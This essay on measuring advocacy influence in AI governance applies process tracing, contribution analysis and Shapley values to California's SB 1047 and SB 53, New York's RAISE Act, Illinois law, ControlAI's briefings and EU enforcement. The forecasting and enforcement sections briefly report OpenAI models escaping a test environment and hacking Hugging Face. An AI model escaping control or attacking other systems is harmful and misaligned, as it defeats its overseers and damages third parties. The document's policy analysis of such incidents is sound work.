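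## How can a law be traced to the people who worked for it?

California's governor signed the state's law on frontier AI (the most capable models) on 29 September 2025. Because that happened only once, researchers can't study it with a randomised experiment, as a think tank could study its briefings by choosing at random which legislators to brief. They have to work backwards from drafts, letters, dates and people's memories to find out who brought the law about.

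Political scientists call this process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence, meaning evidence that helps tell one explanation from another. Process tracing can show that some claims of credit are much more believable than others, though it can't give the kind of answer an experiment gives.

### Process tracing

An investigator starts with a claim that evidence could count against, such as "The senator's staff took the incident-reporting clause from our draft, and the bill would have had no such clause without it." "We influenced the bill" is too vague to test this way. The investigator then writes down the rival explanations for the clause, works out what traces each would probably have left, and looks for them.

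Bayes' rule gives the change in confidence that each piece of evidence justifies:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a group's draft caused a clause, and then finds that the wording matches. If a match is 60% likely when the draft caused the clause and 10% likely when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the initial odds of 3:7 by 6 gives 18:7, which is a probability of 72%. In 100 such cases, the draft would have caused the clause in 30. The wording would match in 18 of those and in 7 of the other 70, so the draft would have caused the clause in 18 of the 25 cases with matching wording.

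Evaluators commonly sort evidence into four tests. Collier classifies them by whether a true claim must pass the test and whether passing is enough to establish the claim. The evidence and percentages below are invented, and each row starts again from a 30% chance that the draft caused the clause.

| Test | Evidence | Probability if the draft caused the clause | Probability if it didn't | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
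|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Staff met the group twice | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | The group sent its draft before the clause appeared | 99% | 50% | 46% | 1% |
| Smoking gun | A staff email says to copy the group's clause | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | A full drafting record names the source | 95% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

A group that sent its draft a week too late can't have caused the clause, but many drafts arrive in time and change nothing. Finding the email would nearly prove that the group caused the clause, but failing to find it means little, since staff rarely write such things down. According to BetterEvaluation, an online guide for evaluators, evidence that could both confirm and rule out a group's influence is rarely available.

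Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think the four names are unnecessary, because evidence always supports a claim to some degree and the likelihood ratio already expresses that degree. They are more concerned that investigators compare a claim with its bare negation, even though the claim could be false in many ways. In their example, a murder suspect's glove is found at the scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

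The same problem affects the matching clause. The 10% figure makes sense if the only other explanation is that staff wrote the clause themselves. But perhaps the group and the staff both copied a safety policy that an AI company had already published. A match might then be 50% likely even if the group's draft had no effect, and the investigator's confidence would rise only from 30% to 34%.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and Fairfield and Charman admit that choosing them involves a good deal of arbitrariness. They suggest, among other things, reporting the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own starting probability. With a ratio of 6, a sceptic who began at 10% should end at 40%, and a supporter who began at 50% should end at 86%. They would still disagree, but they could see that the disagreement was about their starting probabilities and not about the evidence.

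Even scholars often don't test their explanations against rival ones. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, looked at 56 relevant articles in two leading environmental politics journals. Only 10 included some effort to weigh rival explanations against concrete evidence, and none compared how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. An advocacy group writing to its donors has even less reason to make these comparisons.

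### Comparing drafts and asking witnesses

Much of the evidence about who influenced a law is in its successive drafts. An investigator can compare a bill's dated drafts with the dated submissions people sent in, and look for wording that first appears in the bill after somebody proposed it.

When two bills share unusual wording, that is much stronger evidence that one drew on the other than when they share common wording. An early version of New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and cost at least $100 million in computing. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had used the same two conditions. But the 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which most drafters of American AI bills have used as a reference point, so its appearance in both bills is almost no evidence of a link between them.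 The $100 million condition is better evidence that New York's drafters consulted SB 1047.

Even a perfect match between a group's proposal and a law shows only who supplied the words. A senator who has already decided to require incident reports may take a paragraph from whoever offers one. In that case, the group saved the staff some drafting time but didn't cause the requirement. Comparing texts also gives too little credit (or blame) to people who get things taken out, because a company that persuades legislators to delete an audit requirement leaves no words of its own in the law.

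Interviews can fill some of these gaps. The most useful witnesses are people who saw the drafting but gain nothing by praising the group, such as committee staff, reporters and opposing lobbyists. It is better to ask where a clause came from before naming anybody, because officials are polite and will often agree that a group helped. Unprompted credit is stronger evidence when it comes from an opponent of the group than from a friend. If three witnesses all heard the story from the group's director, their accounts should count as little more than one.

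Most of CeSIA's work is private advice, for which interviews may be the only evidence. Interviews work best soon after the event, while people remember who said what, although officials may speak more freely once they have left their jobs.

### Contribution analysis

Many evaluators ask a more modest question, which is whether it is reasonable to believe that a programme helped. Their usual method is contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne set out in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a four-page brief from 2008. It has six steps:

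1. Say what effect is in doubt, how sure the evaluator needs to be, and what else could have produced the result.
2. Write a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the work was supposed to lead to the result, with the assumptions behind each step.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each step, each assumption and each outside influence.
4. Put the story together and find its weakest links.
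5. Collect new evidence on those links.
6. Revise the story, and go back to step 4 if it is still weak.

Mayne accepts that a programme contributed if four conditions hold. The theory must be plausible, and at least some of the key people must agree with it. The programme must have done what it planned, and the expected chain of results must have occurred. Finally, the evaluator must have examined other influences and either found them to be minor or acknowledged their share.

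He also separates what a programme controls, what it influences directly and what it influences only indirectly. A group that wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents controls whether it writes a good memo. It directly influences the staff member who reads the memo, and indirectly influences the legislature's vote and what companies later report. Evidence usually gets weaker at each stage, so an evaluator might reasonably conclude that the memo changed a staff member's mind and leave open whether it changed the law.

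This is a sensible way to organise an inquiry, but the fourth condition is easy to meet. Ten groups on the winning side of a campaign could each write a plausible theory, show that they held their meetings, point to the law and acknowledge that others helped. All ten would count as having contributed, including any that made no difference. Stronger versions avoid this by testing each link in the theory against rival explanations, which amounts to process tracing.

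Evaluators disagree about how much contribution analysis can prove. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes Mayne and a co-author saying that when the evidence confirms the theory and accounts for other major influences, one may conclude that the programme "has made a difference". Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide for advocacy evaluators, says that the method is unsuitable for establishing attribution or return on investment, and better for describing the roles that different people played. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* says that the method is now practised in such varied ways that people are unsure which claims it supports. Contribution analysis therefore doesn't give a donor choosing between two groups the information they most need, which is the return on investment.

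Most advocates have used no formal method. In *Effective Advocacy Evaluation*, Morariu and Brennan (2009) report that only 25% of 211 organisations in a 2008 survey had ever evaluated their advocacy, and 17% had worked with an outside evaluator. They also describe the pressure on advocates to "own" a win that many groups worked for. One adviser to funders told them that grantees panic at the word "evaluation" because they think it means a policy victory.

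### Why credit doesn't add up

Suppose the investigator somehow learns exactly what would have happened without each group. There is still no obvious way to divide the credit.

If three groups worked for a law and it needed all three to pass, each group's counterfactual effect is the whole law, so their effects add up to 300%. If any one of the groups would have been enough, the law would still have passed without one of them, so each group's counterfactual effect is zero, even though the law would have failed if none of them had worked for it.

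Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a solution from game theory. Each group's credit is the change it makes by joining the campaign, averaged over every order in which the groups could join one at a time. Three groups can join in six orders, and each group comes first in two of them and last in two. If all three are necessary, the law passes only when the last one joins, so each group gets 2/6, or a third, of the credit. If any one is enough, the first to join gets the credit, so each again gets a third. The shares always add up to 100%.

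The shares are equal here only because the groups are interchangeable. If a law needs a particular senator and either of two campaign groups, the senator makes the difference when they join second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders. The senator therefore gets two-thirds and each group gets a sixth.

Each group gets a third of the credit in both of the first two cases, but a donor should treat the cases very differently. When all three groups are necessary, the law fails if the donor cuts off any one of them, whereas when any one group is enough, the donor could cut off two and the law would still pass. The Shapley value doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over situations that the donor doesn't face.

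Sempere argues that people who try to maximize their counterfactual credit can make worse decisions as a group. In one example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They could jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate project that does 10. Each would get counterfactual credit for all 15 units of the joint project, so both would prefer it, even though the separate projects would do 20 units in total. With Shapley values, each would get only 7.5 units for the joint project and would prefer to fund a separate one.

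That is right if they can still coordinate. But suppose Bob has already put his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. If Alice joins him, the world gets 15 units. If she follows her Shapley value and funds her own project, the world gets 10 and Bob's money is wasted. So Shapley values seem better for dividing credit afterwards, and for planning jointly, than for deciding what to do once other people's choices are fixed.

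The shares of credit also depend on who counts as one actor. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in an Indian state. If the government counts as a single actor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000, at $2.20 each, for the same work. Evaluators of an AI law would have to decide whether to count the safety groups as one actor or twelve.

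They would also need to know what would have happened with every possible combination of actors. An average issue in Baumgartner and colleagues' study had about 23 advocates, which gives 2²³, or more than 8 million, possible combinations, and only one of them occurred.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's law is a good case for these methods because it is unusually well documented. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have put duties on AI developers, the operators of the computing clusters they use, and auditors. It would also have required a way to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch").

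That September, Newsom asked three academic and think-tank leaders for a report on how to govern AI. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine AI safety frameworks, shows that SB 53 was much lighter than his previous bill. New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction.

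| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE, earlier versions | RAISE, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kill switch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | In the original bill | No | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluation | Duties on auditors | Optional | Required at first | Optional |
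| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | At first | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Test of size, besides 10²⁶ operations | $100 million in computing | $500 million in revenue, for most duties | $100 million in computing | $500 million in revenue |

Several people can plausibly claim credit for SB 53. Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, which Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, calls a "prior version" of SB 53. Supporters of SB 1047 could therefore say that their work led to SB 53, even though SB 1047 itself failed. The governor's experts could say that they showed him what he could sign. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law around the time legislators were discussing these bills, and explicitly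 offered it as a model for them.

The overlap between SB 53 and the experts' recommendations is weak evidence that the experts influenced the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends more public information from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents, and SB 53 has all three. But SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections, incident reporting and a requirement that developers publish a safety framework before the governor asked for a report, so Wiener would probably have put these provisions in his next bill anyway. If they were 95% likely with the report's influence and 90% likely without it, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, so finding them in SB 53 barely raises the probability that the report influenced it.

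The timing of one amendment is more informative. SB 53 did not at first require developers to hire an outside evaluator. In June, Bommasani and colleagues named third-party evaluation as a key way to increase transparency, and in July legislators added the requirement. This timing is consistent with legislators following the report, but bills with annual outside audits were already before the legislatures of New York and Illinois, and Wiener's first bill had also dealt with auditors. Legislators removed the requirement a few weeks later, before the bill reached the governor, so if the report caused the amendment, its effect on that point did not last.

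The report may have influenced the governor's decision to sign the bill more than it influenced the bill's text. It doesn't argue for or against any particular bill, but Newsom had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and could sign this one more comfortably after experts he had chosen endorsed its general approach. The rival explanation is that he would have signed any bill the large AI companies could accept, and that the report gave him a respectable reason.

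Politicians' stated reasons don't easily settle such questions. Fairfield and Charman's 2025 paper discusses an Australian government that refused to ratify the Kyoto climate treaty and blamed America's absence from it. A government worried about free-riding would say this, but a pro-business government that disliked the treaty anyway might well say it too, so Fairfield and Charman treat the statement as weak to moderate evidence that the government was worried about free-riding.

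A similar test applies to Newsom's veto message. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller models might be just as dangerous. If that had been his main reason for the veto, one would expect the bill he signed a year later to cover smaller models. SB 53 keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The final bill also left out a proposal to have the attorney general report on dangers from smaller developers so that the legislature could decide whether to cover them. Newsom may have sincerely held his objection and compromised on it. But the evidence fits better with the view that he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because its duties were too heavy, and therefore that he signed SB 53 because those duties had been removed.

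Some of the credit for later legislation might go to the opponents of SB 1047. According to CSIS, industry pushed back significantly against that bill, and legislators have since dropped the provisions that companies disliked most. CSIS also finds that the remaining duties closely match what leading developers were already doing. Companies' own practices may therefore have made a light transparency law likely in some large state by 2025 or 2026, whoever campaigned for it.

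Some further evidence could narrow this down. Comparing the versions of SB 53 from just before and just after the March draft, and again for the June report, would show which clauses changed. Emails between Wiener's office and the governor's might contain conclusive evidence of the report's influence. The best witnesses would be members of the governor's staff who have since left, who could be asked what he would have signed if the report had never existed.

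People who commented on the draft report can more easily trace their own influence. Bommasani and colleagues name about 25 reviewers, and the final version has a chapter on the feedback the group received and the changes it made. A reviewer could check within three months whether a suggestion had been included in the final report, but not whether it affected the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the final California report and more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The claim that the finished SB 53 caused New York to pass its bill therefore fails a hoop test, because a cause must come before its effect.

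California's SB 53 probably influenced the final text of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The final version replaces the test based on $100 million in computing costs with SB 53's test based on $500 million in revenue. It also lowers the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, as in SB 53. New York's drafters are unlikely to have chosen both numbers independently within a few months. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which California's milder law became the benchmark and the other bills quickly moved towards it.

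The matching numbers show where the text came from, but not why New York wanted it. The AI companies lobbying in Albany were largely the same ones that had lobbied in Sacramento, and a company that has to obey one law will usually prefer the next one to be identical. New York may also have wanted a milder law because the Trump administration was threatening to sue states over AI regulation. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the companies may have used SB 53 as their argument. A 2019 addendum to Collier's article warns investigators not to assume that rival explanations are always mutually exclusive. Fairfield and Charman's 2017 paper suggests splitting them into graded claims, such as "mostly California's example, with some company pressure" and the reverse, then testing those.

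SB 53 may have weakened New York's RAISE Act or saved it from a veto, so it is unclear whether SB 53's supporters can count RAISE as a second victory. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final version doesn't. If SB 53 was the benchmark for the final version, it helped weaken a stronger bill. But Hochul might have vetoed that stronger bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, if California hadn't provided an acceptable alternative. The published texts don't show which account is right. Hochul's negotiating drafts from the autumn of 2025 might, especially any that date from before SB 53 was finished.

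Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. It follows California's SB 53 on the timetable for reporting incidents, the threshold of 50 deaths and the inclusion of AI systems that escape their developers' control. However, it also requires outside evaluation, which neither California nor New York does, so copying SB 53 doesn't explain that clause. Bommasani and colleagues had already noted an Illinois bill with annual outside audits in June 2025, so the requirement probably began in Illinois. Someone who worked on audits there has a better claim to credit for the clause than anyone in California, and could strengthen that claim by showing that legislators considered dropping the clause and kept it after hearing from that person.

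Some of the same people were involved in all of these laws. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, publicly supported SB 1047, reviewed the draft of the governor's report, and chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the report and a vice-chair of another EU working group. CSIS says that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the state bills and the EU code, some funded by the same philanthropists, and describes the result as "coevolution". When so many of the people involved talk to each other for two years, it may be impossible to tell which law an idea came from, even with all the documents.

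### How SB 1047 looked in 2024 and how it looks now

An evaluator counting victories in late 2024 would have scored SB 1047 as zero, because its supporters had spent their effort and goodwill on a controversial bill that did not become law. Today the same evaluator could point to laws in three states that share much of its core, and to a bipartisan draft of a federal bill from June 2026 that CSIS says is built on the same main elements.

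The delay was short by the standards of policy work. SB 53 came about a year after the veto, and RAISE about fifteen months after it. But the veto, the first clear signal, was misleading. An evaluator who scored it as zero was in effect predicting that nothing would come of the bill, and a better evaluator would have estimated the probability that something would. Of the 68 issues on which Baumgartner and colleagues saw no change in two years, ten, or about 15%, had changed two years later. AI was attracting far more attention than the typical issue in that sample, and the governor had just commissioned a report on it, so an estimate of 30% or 40% might have been reasonable in late 2024.

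California eventually passed SB 53, but we still don't know how much credit SB 1047 deserves for it. If there was a 40% chance that the state would have passed a similar law by the end of 2025 without SB 1047, then SB 1047 deserves credit for 0.6 of a law. If the chance was 90%, it deserves credit for 0.1. And if a milder bill could have passed in 2024, SB 1047 may have delayed the law by a year. More time won't settle the question, and may make it harder to answer as memories fade. Interviews in the winter of 2025 would probably have been more useful than interviews in 2030.

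How much the supporters have achieved also depends on what they wanted. If they wanted to require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, they have largely succeeded in California, whether or not developers comply. But they have not given anyone the power to stop a dangerous model, because no state has adopted the kill switch and both California and New York dropped the ban on risky releases.

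California is also an unusually favorable example, since people study SB 1047 partly because something came of it. A group that treated every defeat as a delayed victory would usually be wrong. The judgment of SB 1047's success could also change again. The federal draft that borrows from the state laws would also block states from regulating AI development for three years. If Congress passed it, SB 1047's supporters could claim some influence on a national law but would lose the state laws that were their best evidence of success.

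## How could progress in AI governance be measured as it happens?

Process tracing begins when there is already a result to explain. Campaigners and donors need to know earlier whether the work is succeeding, while they can still change it. Governance has its own version of the chain from activity to reduced risk. Officials notice a problem, some of them commit to acting on it, a government adopts a rule, a regulator enforces it, developers change what they do, and the risk falls. There is something to count at every link:

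| Link | What to count | Delay | Why it might mislead | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lawmakers briefed | None | They may forget the briefing | Brief whoever is easiest to meet |
| Commitment | Lawmakers who publicly back a measure | Weeks to months | Backing it may cost them nothing | Weaken the request until they agree |
| Rule | Proposals that appear in official texts | Months to years | Officials might have written the same thing anyway | Propose what they already plan to do |
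| Enforcement | Known violations that a regulator acts on | Months after the rule takes effect | Dangerous conduct may not break the rule | Pursue trivial violations |
| Developer practice | Developers that pass an outside check against a fixed list | A year or more | They might have changed anyway | Make promises too vague to break |
| Risk | Experts' estimates | None, but nobody can check them | Experts may share the same mistake | Pick experts who already agree |

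### Counting lawmakers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence, publishes detailed figures on attention and commitment. Its staff brief politicians and then ask them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction. Signatories call superintelligent AI a threat to national and global security and ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports giving 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026, all but 14 of them to politicians themselves. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counts 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries by March 2026. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 British politicians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May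 2026, and only about three staff did the briefing. Of the politicians who didn't support the campaign before meeting ControlAI, 48.5% went on to sign.

These numbers give the staff quick feedback. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and the team repeatedly refined its explanation. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to get.

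The 48.5% is harder to interpret because politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. Meetings also can't account for all the signatures. If all of the roughly 160 meetings were with new people, about 78 signed as a result (0.485 × 160), so about 47 signed by another route, such as an email from a constituent. A few might have signed without any campaign, because AI was in the news. García Martínez herself gives some of the credit to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

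lgonza and a co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate. They disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. Their conclusion depends on which politicians one counts. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained 45, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the EU, gained 87. But the People's Pledge figure includes only MPs. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or 35 a year, which is the same as Zero Hour's rate and less than half of the People's Pledge's. In ControlAI's favour, the other two campaigns took up causes that politicians already knew well.

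A campaign can also lose supporters. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, so a campaign should regularly recount its supporters, not just add new ones to the total.

A more demanding request is a better test of politicians' commitment. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. If all of them came from the 93 Westminster politicians who had signed the statement by May, about three-quarters of those signatories went on to support a ban. Even this may have required little commitment, because the government opposed the bill and, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*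 notes, bills introduced this way very rarely become law.

Most of these supporters also don't make AI policy. Using government disclosures, lgonza found that ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Campaigners can't inflate the number of meetings in these disclosures, so it is a useful check on their own count of briefings.

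ControlAI could measure the effect of its briefings by choosing at random which politicians to invite first. It had only one staff member each in Canada and Germany, so most politicians there had to wait anyway. Suppose it invited 200 and left another 200 for later, and after six months 10% of the first group had signed and 1% of the second. The difference of 9 percentage points would be about four times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance.

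### Adopted wording

One of the main ways Segerie, CeSIA's co-founder, measures success is by counting how often official documents that will change an administration's AI policy cite CeSIA's recommendations. For example, CeSIA worked on the questions for the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme that began at the G7 and asks AI companies to answer in public. CeSIA made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the point at which a model's risks would be unreasonable unless the company reduced them. Anyone can look for those questions in the published list, or for CeSIA's section on AI behaviour in the UNESCO draft.

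Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to this measure. According to Segerie, Alfour argues that officials only adopt language they already found acceptable, so a group with many citations has learned to fit in with politics and may not have changed it.

Segerie's account of his memos gives this some support, since he says he often uses them to tell an official that a measure carries no political risk because another official document already uses the same framing. Ideas already in circulation can also produce a match by themselves. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* describes researchers briefing Parliament one day before a Commons committee published conclusions that "closely echo" their work. The committee may have seen the research earlier, but it can't have rewritten its report in a day because of the briefing.

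However, a proposal can be acceptable to everyone and still get left out because officials are busy. Segerie presents the Hiroshima questions as acceptable ideas that nobody had considered. If he is right, the list would have been worse without CeSIA. Alfour's objection shows that the count is biased towards modest proposals, but not that those proposals made no difference.

An evaluator could reduce this bias by giving more credit for less likely successes:

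credit = sum, over adopted proposals, of (1 − chance of adoption without the group)

A policy group can score each adopted clause it proposed by the chance that the clause would not have appeared without the group's work. Ten clauses that each had a 90% chance of appearing anyway are then worth 1 in total, while two that each had a 20% chance are worth 1.6. Someone outside the group should estimate these chances before the negotiations, because afterwards critics tend to think nearly any clause was inevitable, and fundraisers tend to think it would have been impossible without the group. The group should also publish the proposals that officials rejected. If officials never reject any, the group is probably asking for too little.

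ControlAI received such a forecast informally when some MPs and staff who saw its statement said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians then signed. Either the campaign changed what politicians were willing to say, which is the kind of progress Alfour cares about, or the people it asked had misjudged their colleagues. García Martínez concludes that early feedback is noisy, and that she should require much more evidence before changing a message she cares about deeply. She was right about the statement, but a campaigner following the same rule would also keep a message that doesn't work.

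### Forecasts before and after

A campaign can also change the probability of an outcome long before the outcome is known. If forecasters estimate that probability just before and just after the campaign acts, the difference is an estimate of the action's effect.

The letter to Burnham, dated 11 September 2026, is a good example. It also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement on superintelligence. He later told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be the presidency's main goal, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI could claim some credit for this. But Burnham cited the government's own AI Security Institute as his authority, and he said that AI systems building better ones without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

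Suppose forecasters had put the chance of such a G20 goal at 20% on 10 September and 23% on 12 September. The letter would then seem to be worth 3 percentage points. This would be an underestimate if the forecasters had partly expected the letter, because the earlier forecast would already have included some of its effect. The correction is:

effect of the event = change in forecast ÷ (1 − chance that people gave the event beforehand)

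If they had thought a letter like this was 60% likely, its full effect would be 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 points.

A change of 3 points is hard to distinguish from noise. If forecasters' updates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average update of 20 forecasters has a standard error of 2.2 points (10 ÷ √20). About 400 independent forecasters would reduce it to 0.5, but few questions about British AI policy would attract that many. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, have a similar problem when there are few traders. One person with a few hundred pounds, possibly someone who works for the campaign, can move the price.

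Important events also tend to happen around the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), written days after OpenAI revealed this, also mentions a new prime minister, an AI minister who would attend cabinet, and an AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. Comparing forecasts of British policy made before and after that month could not isolate ControlAI's contribution.

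To help with this, forecasters could estimate the chance of a superintelligence law both in Britain and in a similar country with no campaign. If the forecast rises by 6 points for Britain and 4 for the other country, worldwide news probably explains 4 of Britain's points. The remaining 2 probably come from something specific to Britain, though that might be the new prime minister rather than the campaign.

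Public forecasters can't react to a private memo, so this method doesn't suit most of CeSIA's work. Its staff could write down their own forecasts before and after each meeting and show them to a donor later. The staff would be assessing their own work, but the donor could check whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

### Enforcement in California and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), even though the attack looked like an obvious case.

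The reason is probably the definition of loss of control. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but this attack was on computers. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A count of SB 53 reports, used to measure how often developers lose control of their models, would therefore have missed one of the most publicized cases of the year.

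The reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will have to wait for the state's annual anonymised summaries. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the state to begin publishing them. Developers' assessments of the risks from their internal use of AI are also confidential. The people who campaigned for the law may therefore not know whether companies comply, even if state officials find out fairly soon.

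California did act against OpenAI in other ways. In September, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information and said the department was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. The state sued in November, four months after the attack. But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the claims as creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. An evaluator could count the lawsuit as enforcement against an AI developer, but would need other evidence to count it as a success for SB 53.

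*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, the attack exposed a gap. The report therefore recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The EU's code of practice requires reports of more kinds of incidents. According to METR, developers that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not it hurts anyone. But Segerie thinks the EU's AI Act doesn't cover models used only inside a company, so the code might not cover an attack by a model still in testing.

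The AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, which cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* connects to attacks by their models. Companies with inadequate safety precautions can be fined €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

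Progress on the missing summaries is easy to measure, because anyone can check in a year how many of the 30 companies have published one. But the summaries mainly help copyright holders, and all 30 companies could publish them without making a catastrophe any less likely. The safety requests matter more for preventing one, but outsiders can't see the answers, so a regulator that wanted to look busy would send more requests for summaries instead.

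A request for information is also only a preliminary step. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests show that this approach has begun to change, but they do not yet show how many companies were breaking the rules.

### Have developers changed what they do?

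To see whether a rule changed developers' behaviour, we need to know how they behaved before it. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline for the EU in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. In July 2025 they searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, such as safety policies and reports on new models, for statements matching each safety and security measure in the third draft of the code. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

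Repeating this exercise in 2027 would show which practices had spread in companies' documents. Stelling and colleagues recorded what companies wrote and say explicitly that they were not judging legal compliance. A company could therefore match more measures by describing its practices better, without changing them. Many companies also described these practices before the EU could enforce anything, so only later changes should be credited to the code.

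Some of the later change would have happened without the code. Measures that were in the third draft but not in the final code could serve as a comparison group. Suppose the average number of companies describing a measure rose from 5 to 9 for the measures that the EU kept, and from 5 to 8 for those it dropped. The code's effect would then be about one company per measure, rather than four. The EU may have dropped measures that companies particularly disliked, which would make the code look more effective than it was.

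Audits could show whether companies follow their published commitments. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, two years after the state approved the law. But according to METR, the auditor will check whether a developer followed the required procedures and its own published safety framework, not whether its models are safe. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments but also to make weaker ones. An evaluator should therefore track how demanding the frameworks are as well as how often companies comply with them.

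Ratings like the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, combine many such judgements into one letter grade per developer. An average can hide the part that matters most. A company with a B (3 points) for publishing its policies and an F (0) for its plans to control very capable systems would average 1.5. If it publishes more and raises the B to an A (4), its average rises to 2, a C, although its plans are as bad as before. Grades can also change because the graders or criteria did. Raters could check for this by having the same people grade last year's documents alongside this year's, with the dates removed.

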